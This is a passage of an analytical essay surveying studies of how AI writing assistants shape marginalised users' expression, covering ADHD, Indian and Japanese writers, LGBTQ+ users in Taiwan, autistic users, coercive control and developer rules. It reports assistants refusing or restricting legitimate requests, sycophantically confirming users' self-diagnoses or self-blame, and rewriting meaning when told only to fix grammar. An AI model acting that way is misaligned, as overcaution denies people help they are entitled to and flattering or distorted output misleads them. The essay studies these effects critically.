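In the second thesis, Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi (2025), in *Prompt Engineering for Hermeneutical Justice in LLMs*, seven adults with ADHD rated GPT-4o's answers to questions such as why people with ADHD often feel misunderstood in healthcare. Each participant rated one answer to a plain question, one that GPT-4o gave after considering a broader question, and one that it gave after an instruction to answer as a slow and thoughtful person. The median ratings, out of 5, were as follows:

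| Prompt | Clear | Fits experience of ADHD | Recognises social barriers | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Broader question first | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Thoughtful persona | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The low rating for social barriers agrees with Zhang's finding about work. One participant complained that the answers focused on the individual and neglected things that someone with ADHD can hardly control. Yet the rating rose from 2 to 4 with an instruction that didn't mention society, which suggests GPT-4o could give the wider explanation but didn't do so by default. The sample of seven people, all aged 18 to 26, is too small to support a confident conclusion.

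Zhang attributes the hopeful endings to tuning, arguing that raters reward emotional stability and penalise anger and despair. Another thesis, *Unheard and Misunderstood* (Mockaitytė, 2025), also argues that tuning on human feedback may exclude the way people with ADHD express themselves, but it is a literature review with no experiment. Zhang's explanation of the endings is plausible, since preference tuning can amplify raters' mild preferences. Tuning isn't needed to explain the clinical vocabulary, because much of what people publish about ADHD is clinical.

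### Indian writers and American suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) examined users' own text to find out whether an assistant changes what people write. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 65 of the 118 participants to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words whenever the writer paused.

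| Average | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Time per piece without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per piece with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suggestions gave Americans a greater gain in efficiency, but both groups saved a similar amount of time. The inequality appears only when the researchers divide each writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted:

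efficiency per suggestion = words per second / suggestions accepted

Accepting more suggestions lowers a person's score on this measure, even if their speed stays the same. If two people each write 60 words in 150 seconds, both write 0.4 words per second, but one who accepted four suggestions scores 0.10 and one who accepted five scores 0.08. Indian participants also edited a suggestion in 63.5% of their pieces and Americans in 59.4%, but a difference that small could easily be chance in a study of this size.

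The content of the suggestions is better evidence that the tool suited Indians less well. GPT-4o's first suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. Its first suggested celebrity was never the one the participant wrote about. GPT-4o adapted once the text contained some Indian context, so a writer who kept typing could get more suitable suggestions.

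To see whether the suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike, the researchers used a model that converts each piece into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. For two embeddings x and y, the similarity is:

cosine similarity = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

Similar texts score closer to 1. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, but American writing towards unaided Indian writing by only 0.12. Both effects are small, and the significance tests treat thousands of pairs as independent although they come from 118 people.

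Cosine similarity can also mislead when texts differ in length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same Reddit comments to different lengths and found that, with one embedding model, their average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. This probably doesn't explain the result for Indian writers, because the pieces compared for that result were similar in length.

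In a second test that supports the conclusion, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell whether an Indian or an American had written each piece. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contain few references to food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the emails written with suggestions, so the suggestions removed most of the difference the classifier had relied on.

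Religious detail also became rarer. Unaided essays about Diwali often mentioned worship, and one described praying to the goddess Laxmi with the family. Essays written with suggestions were more likely to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Different people wrote the two sets, so the comparison can't show that any one writer left out a prayer. Still, suggestions could plausibly lead religious or conservative users in any country to leave out such details. A Christian writing to her pastor about a sin might accept the suggested word "mistake", and the pastor might then not realize that she is asking for forgiveness rather than reassurance.

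Indian participants, however, used a greater variety of words with suggestions than without, matching the Americans. A writer can therefore use more varied words while saying less about her own customs.

### Drafts and edits by newer models

Experiments with models newer than GPT-4o have found similar effects. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write difficult emails to a boss in their own languages. Participants wrote one email unaided, one with a direct draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the candidate drafts. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other signs of indirectness per 100 words.

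The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70, while the indirect one changed it by only 0.23. Among Americans, the indirect draft raised the count by 4.90 and the direct one changed it by 0.53. The drafts therefore influence people in both directions, including people whose culture dominates the training data.

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. But on average, between 87% and 95% of each final email came from the draft. The same pattern can then appear even if writers are equally willing to accept every draft, because a draft further from a writer's own style changes her email more. Suppose her own style scores 8 and 90% of her email comes from the draft. A draft that scores 4 would bring the email to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4, a drop of 3.6, while a draft that scores 8.5 would raise it by only 0.45.

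The experiment also exaggerates what most users would encounter. The researchers chose the pairs of drafts that differed most in style. They analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which left out more than a third of the Americans. One American who didn't ask for any drafts wanted to write "from how I really felt". Models also wrote more indirectly when the researchers prompted them in Japanese, so an ordinary Japanese user would often get a more suitable draft than the experiment's direct one.

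Essays written with a language model can differ from unaided ones in content as well as wording. In a study reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 had it write much of the essay. These heavy users were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than people with no assistance. They were about as satisfied with their essays, but felt that the writing was less creative and less in their own voice. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote much as the unaided group did.

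Some of the neutrality may have come from the users rather than the model. Participants chose how much to rely on the model, and those with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. To avoid this problem, the researchers could have compared everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't.

Abdulhai and colleagues' other experiment avoids this problem because it used 86 existing essays about self-driving cars, which students had written in 2021 and revised after an expert's feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students had, sometimes even when told to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When correcting the grammar,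 Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason.

When told to make minimal edits, the models also cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. This could matter a great deal when someone discloses abuse. If a model changed "He hits me when he drinks" to "alcohol-related violence has occurred in the home", a housing officer would have to ask who is violent and who is in danger, and might not. The experiment used essays about cars, so it can't show how often models do this to accounts of abuse.

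In the general revisions among these edits, the models used 24% to 38% more negative words, and also more positive ones. This suggests that models don't simply soften what people write, since an edited text can be more impersonal without being milder.

### Which stage of training is responsible

These experiments used finished models, so their results could come from pretraining, tuning for helpfulness or safety tuning. Pretraining alone could probably explain the results for the Indian writers. Christmas is a likely continuation of "my favourite festival is" in English web text, and no safety rule requires a model to suggest it. The formal tone of edited essays could come from raters who prefer polished prose. Safety tuning more plausibly explains the neutral opinions, because a developer may train a model to avoid taking sides, though money and happiness is hardly a dangerous subject.

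Autocomplete is an unusually fair way to test whether a suggestion comes from the training text or from safety tuning, because a pretrained model can continue a sentence even though it is a poor assistant. Researchers could repeat the experiment with three versions of one model: the pretrained version, a version tuned only on ordinary instructions, and a version whose tuning also included safety examples. If all three suggested Christmas, the training text would be the likely cause. If the first two continued a survivor's sentence with "raped me" and only the third suggested "hurt me", safety tuning would be responsible for the milder word.

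For edits and explanations, researchers could leave out the pretrained version, which follows instructions badly, and compare the other two. *Who Pays More for Safety?* reports training such a pair. Researchers could have both versions answer QueerAF's questions or edit accounts of abuse, then count how often each one replaces a blunt word, leaves out the person responsible or presents a personal account as a public controversy.

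### Changed wording and lost ability

An Indian participant who accepted a suggested line about sweets could still have told a friend about the prayers. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment noticed that their essays were not in their own voice, so they evidently still knew what it was. In both cases the assistant changed the writing, but there is no sign that the writers lost the ability to express themselves.

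Repeated use might have a larger effect than a single session. Sakai and colleagues studied only one session, and say it remains unknown whether repeated exposure to unsuitable drafts changes how people write without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research that found people are starting to adopt the language of models even in speech, which suggests that some effects continue after the suggestions stop. But people can pick up new words without losing old ones, and most can write formally at work and bluntly to a friend.

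A study of lasting effects would need to separate habit from ability. Researchers could have people write about a painful experience before, during and after several months of using an assistant. If a participant's unaided account became vaguer, her habits would have changed. The researchers could then tell her that a housing officer had misunderstood the account and ask her to explain again. If she could say plainly what had happened, she would have kept the ability. Suppose instead that she couldn't, though she could at the start, and that people who had used no assistant showed no such decline. She would then have lost an ability that matters in Fricker's sense.

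Being understood depends partly on the listener, so a user could lose the ability to make herself understood without forgetting any words. Sakai and colleagues suggest that people who receive many AI-assisted emails may come to expect that style. If housing officers grew used to calm, impersonal letters, they might take a blunt one for exaggeration. Even a woman who had never used an assistant would then find it harder to make an officer understand the danger she was in. Researchers could test this by showing the same blunt letter to officers who had spent weeks reading AI-assisted letters and to officers who hadn't, and asking both groups how urgently the writer needed to move.

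## Assistants that help people find words

Assistants may also give users words they lacked. Wendy Sanford learned about postpartum depression only because she went to a meeting where activists already had the concept. Today she could describe her symptoms to an assistant at any hour, without knowing what to search for or telling anyone she knows. If assistants regularly offer people like her the terms they need, a user who sometimes gets a refusal may still be better able to explain her experiences than she would be without an assistant.

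Many people do use assistants this way, as Varadarajan and colleagues' survey found, but that doesn't show that they come away with better words.

### A chatbot for LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan

*Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, is unusual in aiming to reduce hermeneutical injustice. Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in May 2019, but in a referendum six months earlier most voters had opposed recognising it in the Civil Code. Many LGBTQ+ people there still face hostility online.

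The researchers first interviewed 10 LGBTQ+ people aged 21 to 24. One woman had noticed her feelings for other girls in elementary school, but had no word for them until she found anonymous lesbian chat apps. A man who had thought of himself as gay read about pansexuality after he started dating a trans man. But most of the interviewees' current difficulties came after they had found the words. When they saw a hostile post, 8 of the 10 looked in the comments for someone who had already answered it. An asexual interviewee could rarely find such an answer outside asexual communities, and said that arguing with strangers was like giving them "free lessons". This is closer to the position of Tyler Ford, whom strangers fail to understand, than to Sanford's.

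Eight people, two of them from the interviews, then took part in design workshops. They wanted to describe themselves in their own words instead of choosing from fixed categories, and to see and correct what the system believed about them. The researchers built a chatbot called Queerbot, which has four modes:

- **Reflection:** it asks about the user's experiences and views, and adds the answers to a profile that the user can edit.
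- **Validation:** it acknowledges a hurtful experience and describes similar ones that other users have agreed to share.
- **Discussion:** it relates a post to gender theory and to articles by local LGBTQ+ writers.
- **Allyship:** it drafts several possible replies to a post.

### How the chatbot finds its material

Queerbot relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant texts before a language model writes its answer. It works roughly as follows:

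1. The developers collect texts. Queerbot's include theory, community articles, and books, films and forums that participants had found helpful.
2. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the system stores the list with the text.
3. When a user sends a message, the same model converts it into numbers too.
4. The system finds the stored texts whose numbers are most similar to the message's, often by cosine similarity.
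5. It adds those texts to the prompt, and the language model writes an answer that draws on them.

As an invented example, suppose that each list had only two numbers. A post asking whether asexuality is just an excuse is (0.6, 0.8), a guide to asexuality is (0.8, 0.6), and an article on marriage law is (1, 0). All three have a length of 1, so the cosine similarity is simply the sum of the products:

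post and guide: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

post and article: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The system would therefore give the model the guide. Queerbot's prompt also contains the user's whole profile and instructions for the chosen mode. Each profile item starts with a confidence score of 2, which changes as the user talks, and the system deletes any item whose score reaches 0.

Retrieval can make up for some of what pretraining filters remove. If a blocklist discarded most pages by lesbian writers, a developer can supply such pages to the model when a user needs them. Retrieval can't make a model answer if safety tuning leads it to refuse, or if a classifier blocks the message first. But Queerbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary commercial model, and the participants could evidently discuss discriminatory posts with it.

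### From a hostile post to a reply

Eleven new participants tried Queerbot in five workshops of about 90 minutes each. They looked through a mock social media feed of real posts, with the names changed, and copied the ones they wanted to discuss into the chatbot. Queerbot responded to a dismissive comment such as "who cares about your gender?" by saying that "many others share your feelings" and describing other people's similar experiences.

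The participants then used the allyship mode to answer posts. In one post, a man said that his fiancée had come out as asexual, and asked whether this was an excuse for not being attracted to him. A trans participant who worked as a caregiver thought the man needed emotional support, but also "desperately needs accurate knowledge about asexuality". Queerbot drafted replies in several tones, with supporting resources, and the participant could choose one that offered both emotional support and accurate information. In this example, the man lacks a concept and his fiancée suffers for it. A good reply to him could help her without her having to explain herself again.

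The participants mostly liked the chatbot, Queerbot. One had described an unpleasant encounter without using the word "misogyny", and found it useful when Queerbot brought the word up. This person probably knew the word already, but being reminded of a concept can be enough to change how someone understands an event. Several participants preferred Queerbot's longer descriptions of them to labels. Another participant found its comfort "a little hollow compared to real people".

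The study shows that a chatbot can offer apt concepts to people who want them, and that some users value this. It can't show that Queerbot made anyone better at expressing themselves, because it had no control group. Participants might have gained as much from Gemini without the added material, or simply from spending 90 minutes with other LGBTQ+ people. All outcomes were self-reported, and participants may have held back criticism because two of the researchers ran the sessions and the whole group could see the poster where they wrote their reflections. Most participants were students in northern Taiwan. They had also sent in journal entries and favourite resources beforehand to personalise the system, so it had much more information about them than an ordinary assistant has about a new user.

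### Autistic people and ChatGPT

*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, by people who said they were autistic. Some used it to organise their thoughts, and one said it made sense of "the rambles of my autistic brain". Another typed that they were overwhelmed at a public pool and got help immediately. Others found precise language for ways of thinking that they had struggled to describe, and came to feel understood rather than defective.

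Many used ChatGPT to translate between their own way of writing and the one colleagues expected. One wanted to tell a colleague that they had contacted him three times in a week and got only vague promises, while their own users were furious. ChatGPT wrote that the writer's part of the system was working correctly and that the colleague would need to take the lead. By Fraser's test this is probably an improvement for the immediate purpose, since the colleague is more likely to conclude that he should fix the problem and less likely to think the writer is rude. But if the writer later complained about being ignored, the email would be poor evidence because it leaves out the three attempts.

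One user relied on ChatGPT for this help more and more, until they "couldn't even send an email" without it. They called the result the "ultimate masking" (masking means suppressing autistic traits to fit in). This is closer to a lost ability than anything in the studies of refusals, but it happened because the assistant helped too readily, and less safety tuning would not have prevented it.

The posts can't show how common these experiences are, because people who post about ChatGPT are likely to have strong feelings about it, and Ma and colleagues report themes rather than their frequency. But autistic people elsewhere have described similar benefits. According to *NeuroBridge* (2025), Jang and colleagues found that autistic people preferred language models to coworkers for help with communication at work, because the models were more available, neutral and private. *NeuroBridge* describes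 a tool that helps non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating. Such a tool is a better remedy for contributory injustice than an assistant that rewrites autistic people's messages, because the listener is the one who has to change.

### Coaching people to say what they feel

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled study of a related skill, expressing empathy. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, they asked 968 people to comfort a language model that described realistic troubles. The participants reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. Those randomly assigned to receive personalised feedback from a model expressed significantly more empathy, and their messages did not become more alike.

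The participants were responding to someone else's troubles, so the experiment can't show that coaching helps people describe their own. It does show that a model can help people put into words something they already feel. It is also encouraging that the coaching didn't homogenise the messages, whereas GPT-4o's suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. This may be because Kumar and colleagues' participants got advice about their messages, while Agarwal and colleagues' participants could accept ready-made phrases.

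### Naming coercive control

Women whose partners control them often blame themselves, so their requests are a good test of whether an assistant will offer a concept the user hasn't asked for. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) uses an invented request from a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. She has decided she was wrong to refuse, and asks for help with a letter that apologises and says it is all her fault. The researchers varied the boyfriend's stated reason and how upset he was, translated the request into nine languages, and collected 3,528 replies from seven models.

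GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. They also nearly always called the situation control, challenged the woman's self-blame and affirmed her right to decide. In these replies, caution came with a concept that she could use. The other five models were much less consistent. The table shows the percentage of their replies that declined the letter, and the percentage that named the control for three of the four reasons that the researchers gave the boyfriend:

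| Language | Declined the letter | Named control: he loves her | Named control: to keep her safe | Named control: his ex hurt him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 76 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| English | 70 | 64 | 61 | 54 |
| Russian | 55 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Arabic | 50 | 60 | 73 | 50 |
| Hindi | 36 | 53 | 83 | 40 |
| Chinese | 20 | 60 | 70 | 63 |

Whether the five models refused to write the letter was largely separate from whether they named the control. In Chinese, they rarely refused, but they named the control about as often as in English. In Russian, they named it in at least 83% of replies for each of the four reasons, yet they wrote the letter or offered a gentler version almost half the time. A count of refusals would therefore be a poor measure of whether a woman had learned a word for her situation.

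Chang and colleagues treat writing the letter as a failure. They reject the objection that this is paternalistic, because a good reply tells the woman that the decision is hers. That is a good defence of calling her boyfriend's behaviour controlling, since she can ignore the label if she disagrees, but a weaker defence of refusing to write the letter. If he is dangerous, appeasing him tonight may be the safest thing she can do. A reply that calls his behaviour controlling and asks whether she is safe might serve her better than a refusal.

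The study tested finished models without comparing them to untuned versions, so it can't show whether safety tuning makes a model more likely to name control. The requests were also scripted, and a real woman might reject the concept or accept it only after hearing it several times.

### Wrong labels and agreeable ones

An assistant that readily offers names for experiences will sometimes offer the wrong one. In Ma and colleagues' study, one user had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria for autism and said it confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. Another user warned that ChatGPT is "coded to agree with you".

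Agreement from an assistant that agrees with nearly everyone is weak evidence. Suppose that 40% of the people who ask whether they are autistic really are, and that an assistant says yes to 95% of those who are and 80% of those who aren't. The chance that someone who gets a yes is autistic is:

(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.38 / 0.86 ≈ 44%

These figures are invented, but they show how a user could become certain even though the answer had barely changed the odds. A wrong label may also affect later answers, because models can give different advice to people who disclose autism. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) reports discussions with 11 autistic participants about this difference.

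Agreeing with a user can also reinforce a harmful interpretation she already holds. Chang and colleagues found that in Hindi and Chinese, 49% of replies from the five less consistent models endorsed the woman's self-blame or presented the tracking as devotion, compared with 10% in English. Human coders did not check this measure separately, so it is less certain than the others. A woman who asks for help and is told she is right to blame herself may later find it harder to call the tracking "control". This is the kind of distortion Falbo describes.

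Feelings are also hard for language models to label. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) tested how well seven small open models identify emotions in text. Their F1 scores were between 0.06 and 0.29 when choosing among 28 emotions, and between 0.22 and 0.43 when choosing among four broad categories. Choosing among four options is easier anyway, and the largest assistants probably do much better. But someone who knows she feels bad and wants to know whether it is guilt or shame needs the finer distinction.

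A suggested feeling can also replace the user's own. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an earlier study in which users of DiaryMate, a tool that suggests sentences for a diary, adopted the model's emotional framing in place of their own. A diary may have no other reader to notice that the framing doesn't fit.

One remedy is for the assistant to ask questions before it offers words. The chatbot in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) was instructed to ask questions that would help users find new ways of seeing a problem, rather than suggest them itself. *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* (2026) proposes that follow-up questions could help people refine how they describe feelings that are ambiguous or hard to articulate.

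A small student project gives some support for asking users guiding questions. In *An Interface to Amplify Marginalized Voices*, Turgut asked people with ADHD to correct a language model's stereotyped text about a girl with ADHD. One participant, using a basic form, wrote only that the text used harmful stereotypes. Another, using an interface that split the text into parts and asked guiding questions, wrote that the girl has bursts of energy which can make her seem loud. The guided corrections were generally more concrete, but the project's poster gives no sample size or statistics.

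Questions alone would not have given Sanford the term she needed. An assistant could ask about her symptoms first, then mention postpartum depression as one possibility and explain what would count against it. She could then discuss the term with a doctor or other mothers. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* also recommends that such systems accept a person's choice not to decide, so she could say that no label fits yet.

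### Private help and shared concepts

Even an assistant that always gave the right label could do harm if it kept people from talking to each other. Carmita Wood's group needed a term that did not yet exist. Suppose that in 1975 each woman had described her boss's behaviour to an assistant trained on the writing of the time, rather than to the other women. It might have sympathised and suggested a transfer, but it would have had no established term to offer. Each woman might have felt better and stayed at home, without learning that the others had the same story.

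Some users turn to assistants instead of people. One autistic user in Ma and colleagues' study took difficult emotions to ChatGPT so as not to "overburden the people I love". That may well have been considerate, but loved ones also learn from such conversations. The asexual interviewee in Taiwan had spent years explaining their experiences to close friends, who were not very sensitive at first but gradually came to understand. They now share the interviewee's anger at hurtful posts. A chatbot could have comforted the interviewee much sooner, but the friends would have learned nothing from it.

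Private help may not always have this effect. Ma and colleagues studied thousands of public posts in which autistic people compare their experiences of ChatGPT, so at least these users did not stop talking to each other, though people who did stop would not appear in the data. Words can also make it easier to join a group, since someone who has just learned the term "asexual" can search for other asexual people.

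Queerbot's design also matters because it recommends local communities and lets users share summaries of their conversations, which it can show to others in a similar position. One participant called it a "bridge" to other people's experiences. Ordinary assistants could also suggest groups, but one user's private conversation doesn't usually help the next person with the same problem discover that she is not alone.

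Researchers could test which effect is stronger by randomly giving some people with a recent painful experience access to an assistant, then counting how often both groups discuss the experience with friends or in forums over several months. They would also need to look at what happens in those discussions, because a group that talks less but has better words might still develop new concepts faster.

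### Where else users can turn

Friends are a good substitute for an assistant if they are willing to listen and have the right concepts, or can learn them. But they can fail to respond. One of the Taiwanese interviewees posted about something hurtful, and when nobody liked the posts, she reread them and concluded that she must be the problem. Comment sections are just as unreliable. One interviewee looked there for support after bullies had forced a celebrity to come out, and found many homophobic remarks.

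Some people have no friends to ask because someone has cut them off. *Toward an Agential Conception of Hermeneutical Injustice* argues that some perpetrators of domestic violence deliberately isolate their victims from the concepts they would need to recognise the abuse. An assistant could be especially valuable to such a victim, and a refusal could be especially harmful. But she may not be able to use an assistant safely if her partner reads her phone. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* reports that specialist clinics for people whose abusers use technology against them have too few staff, so many survivors look for help online.

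A search engine is a good substitute for an assistant when the user knows what to search for. A woman who has heard of coercive control can find a definition in seconds, but one who thinks she has upset a loving boyfriend is more likely to search for how to apologise, and the results may not mention control.

Another assistant may do better, but access to the best ones is unequal. Chang and colleagues note that in June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were free only within tight limits, which a long conversation or repeated visits would soon exceed. DeepSeek and Qwen allowed much more free use. In Chinese, DeepSeek's model declined to write the letter in only 2% of cases, compared with 84% in English, but it did less to name the control and counter the self-blame. A woman in Taipei who can't afford a subscription may therefore have to rely on the assistant that helps her least.

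The same assistant can also matter more to one user than to another. For *Generative artificial intelligence and epistemic injustice*, researchers interviewed ten university students. Those from the Global South often relied on generative AI out of necessity, for example to get access to paywalled research, while those from the Global North found it convenient but not essential. The sample is very small and the interviews were about academic work rather than personal experience, but the findings suggest that researchers should ask what alternatives each user has before judging how much a refusal harms them.

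Users also have to realise that they need a substitute. A refusal is obvious, so someone who gets one can rephrase her request, try another model or call a friend. But if an assistant writes the apology without mentioning control, the woman has what she asked for and no reason to look for a substitute.

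## Developers' rules and the reasons for caution

Developers can decide in advance how an assistant should treat a request such as the apology letter. OpenAI describes such decisions in its Model Spec, last updated in August 2026, and Anthropic does so in a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. In these documents, both companies already reject many of the refusals and stock replies that users complain about. They have serious reasons for most of the remaining restrictions, though a few could obstruct people who need to be blunt.

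### Hard rules and defaults

Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), those at the top two levels are hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. The rest are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No sexual content involving minors |
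| System | OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | Businesses that build on the model | Information on medical and legal matters, but no definitive advice |
| User | Users who ask explicitly | Empathy and referrals in conversations about mental health |
| Guideline | Users, even by implication | No swearing |

A user who has had a terrible day might tell ChatGPT that she wants to talk but doesn't want a hotline number. ChatGPT can respect her wish, because offering crisis resources to someone who is upset is a user-level default, which users can override. But if she seems to be in imminent danger of harming herself, a root-level rule requires ChatGPT to urge her to get help, whatever she has asked for.

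Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) prefer to train good judgment, and keep firm rules mainly for cases where errors would have severe consequences or where people could exploit flexibility. They worry that training a model to follow a narrow rule may change its behaviour more broadly than its developer intended. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. They also admit that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. An outsider can check whether Claude included a hotline number more easily than whether it was right to leave one out.

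### Sensitive subjects

In a root-level rule, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models never to refuse unless another rule requires it, and not to avoid topics in a way that, at scale, "may shut out some viewpoints from public life". This is close to Fricker's concern about who gets to shape shared concepts. The Model Spec's examples of rejected replies include refusals to explain sexual intercourse and to write a paragraph against conversion therapy.

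The rules on slurs are less clear. A root-level rule forbids hateful content aimed at protected groups, and OpenAI gives slurs as an example. ChatGPT may quote hateful language for analysis or education, but the rule doesn't mention friends who use a reclaimed word affectionately. A gay man who wants the f-slur in a wedding speech could argue that his joke demeans nobody. If he has already written the line, he might also benefit from an exception that lets ChatGPT edit sensitive text supplied by the user, though it is unclear whether this covers slurs.

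Sexual content involving minors is the only content OpenAI prohibits in all circumstances. ChatGPT may still discuss such abuse in a factual tone, including when a user describes her own experience, provided the discussion isn't graphic. A survivor can therefore write that her uncle raped her when she was nine and get a useful reply. But if she is preparing a police statement that has to describe exactly what he did, ChatGPT apparently has to decline to edit the most detailed part, although it could give that help to a woman raped as an adult. This is because the exception for editing a user's own text expressly does not apply to prohibited content.

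Developers have good reason to be this strict, because anyone who wanted such material could claim that it was testimony. The survivor may also be able to get better help from a lawyer or a specially trained police officer. But if she has told nobody else, she loses help with the words that are hardest to write.

### Distress and diagnosis

When someone discusses their mental health, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to acknowledge their feelings and help them explore what they are experiencing. ChatGPT "should never change or quit the conversation". One of the replies to a suicidal user that OpenAI rejects says that the assistant is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives the number of a crisis line. The stock replies that users complained about in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* therefore break OpenAI's rules.

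The same guidance tells ChatGPT not to provide diagnoses, which could be a problem for someone like Wendy Sanford, who needed the term "postpartum depression". OpenAI's rule on medical advice suggests a solution in its example of a user who asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. The approved reply names orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure, as a typical cause, and adds that dehydration or medication can bring it on. The rejected reply tells the user that they have it. By analogy, ChatGPT could offer Sanford the term as one possible explanation, though a model that interpreted the ban too broadly would withhold it.

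For possible delusions, such as a user's belief that television newscasters can read their thoughts, OpenAI asks for a reply that sympathizes with the feeling without endorsing the belief. But when a user reports that someone is hanging around outside at night and won't leave, OpenAI approves a reply that treats this as true and gives safety steps. A woman who suspects that her former husband has hidden a tracker in her car falls between these examples, and ChatGPT would have to decide which one her message resembles.

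### One letter under both documents

A woman might write a letter telling her housing officer that her husband rapes her when he drinks, then ask an assistant to make it more professional.

Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should first check whether a hard rule forbids the task. A system-level rule restricts depictions of non-consensual sex but allows them in suitable contexts, and ChatGPT may edit sensitive text that the user supplies. Another hard rule requires it to try to prevent imminent harm, so it could suggest safety precautions, though without judging her or telling her what to do about her marriage. It then has to interpret "professional". OpenAI tells its models to follow the intent of an instruction as well as its literal wording, and the letter is meant to get her somewhere safe to live. Replacing "rapes me" with "difficulties in my marriage" would make the letter sound professional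 but defeat that purpose.

Claude would reach the same result by different reasoning. Askell and colleagues ask it to consider the user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated preferences, right to make her own decisions, and wellbeing. They give the example of a user who asks for an essay to flow better and probably doesn't want its content changed. Here, the user wants a better letter because she wants to move, and she presumably expects the facts to stay the same.

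Both documents therefore support a letter that keeps the word "rapes", perhaps accompanied by a question about whether she is safe tonight. But in neither case does this depend on a rule that specifically protects a user's blunt words. It depends on how well the model identifies what a housing officer needs to know, and models have changed writers' meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. OpenAI could make this protection explicit by adding an example in which the approved edit keeps the blunt word and the rejected one softens it.

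### Rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and support, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what they can expect.

These rules have root authority. OpenAI tells ChatGPT to choose the safer option when a serious safety concern conflicts with a teenager's intellectual freedom. ChatGPT must not take part in romantic roleplay with teenagers, or help them hide from trusted caregivers any symptoms, messages or supplies connected with unsafe behaviour. If it declines a request, it should suggest involving a trusted adult or a professional.

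These rules don't stop a 15-year-old boy from asking whether he might be gay, and OpenAI's general guidance favours factual answers about sex. The greater danger is that a model will tell him to talk to his parents when his father would throw him out of the house. OpenAI's list of people to suggest also includes counsellors and helplines, so a careful reply can avoid this. The rule about secrets covers unsafe behaviour, which doesn't include being gay, but a model might learn to discourage secrecy in general, just as tuned models learn to refuse harmless phrases.

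A girl whose stepfather abuses her needs similar care. OpenAI specifies *trusted* adults, which should exclude him, but ChatGPT can't identify the adults she trusts unless she names them, either unprompted or when asked. Parents with linked accounts can also receive safety notifications in some high-risk situations, so a notification could go to the wrong person. OpenAI limits what these notifications contain, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it.

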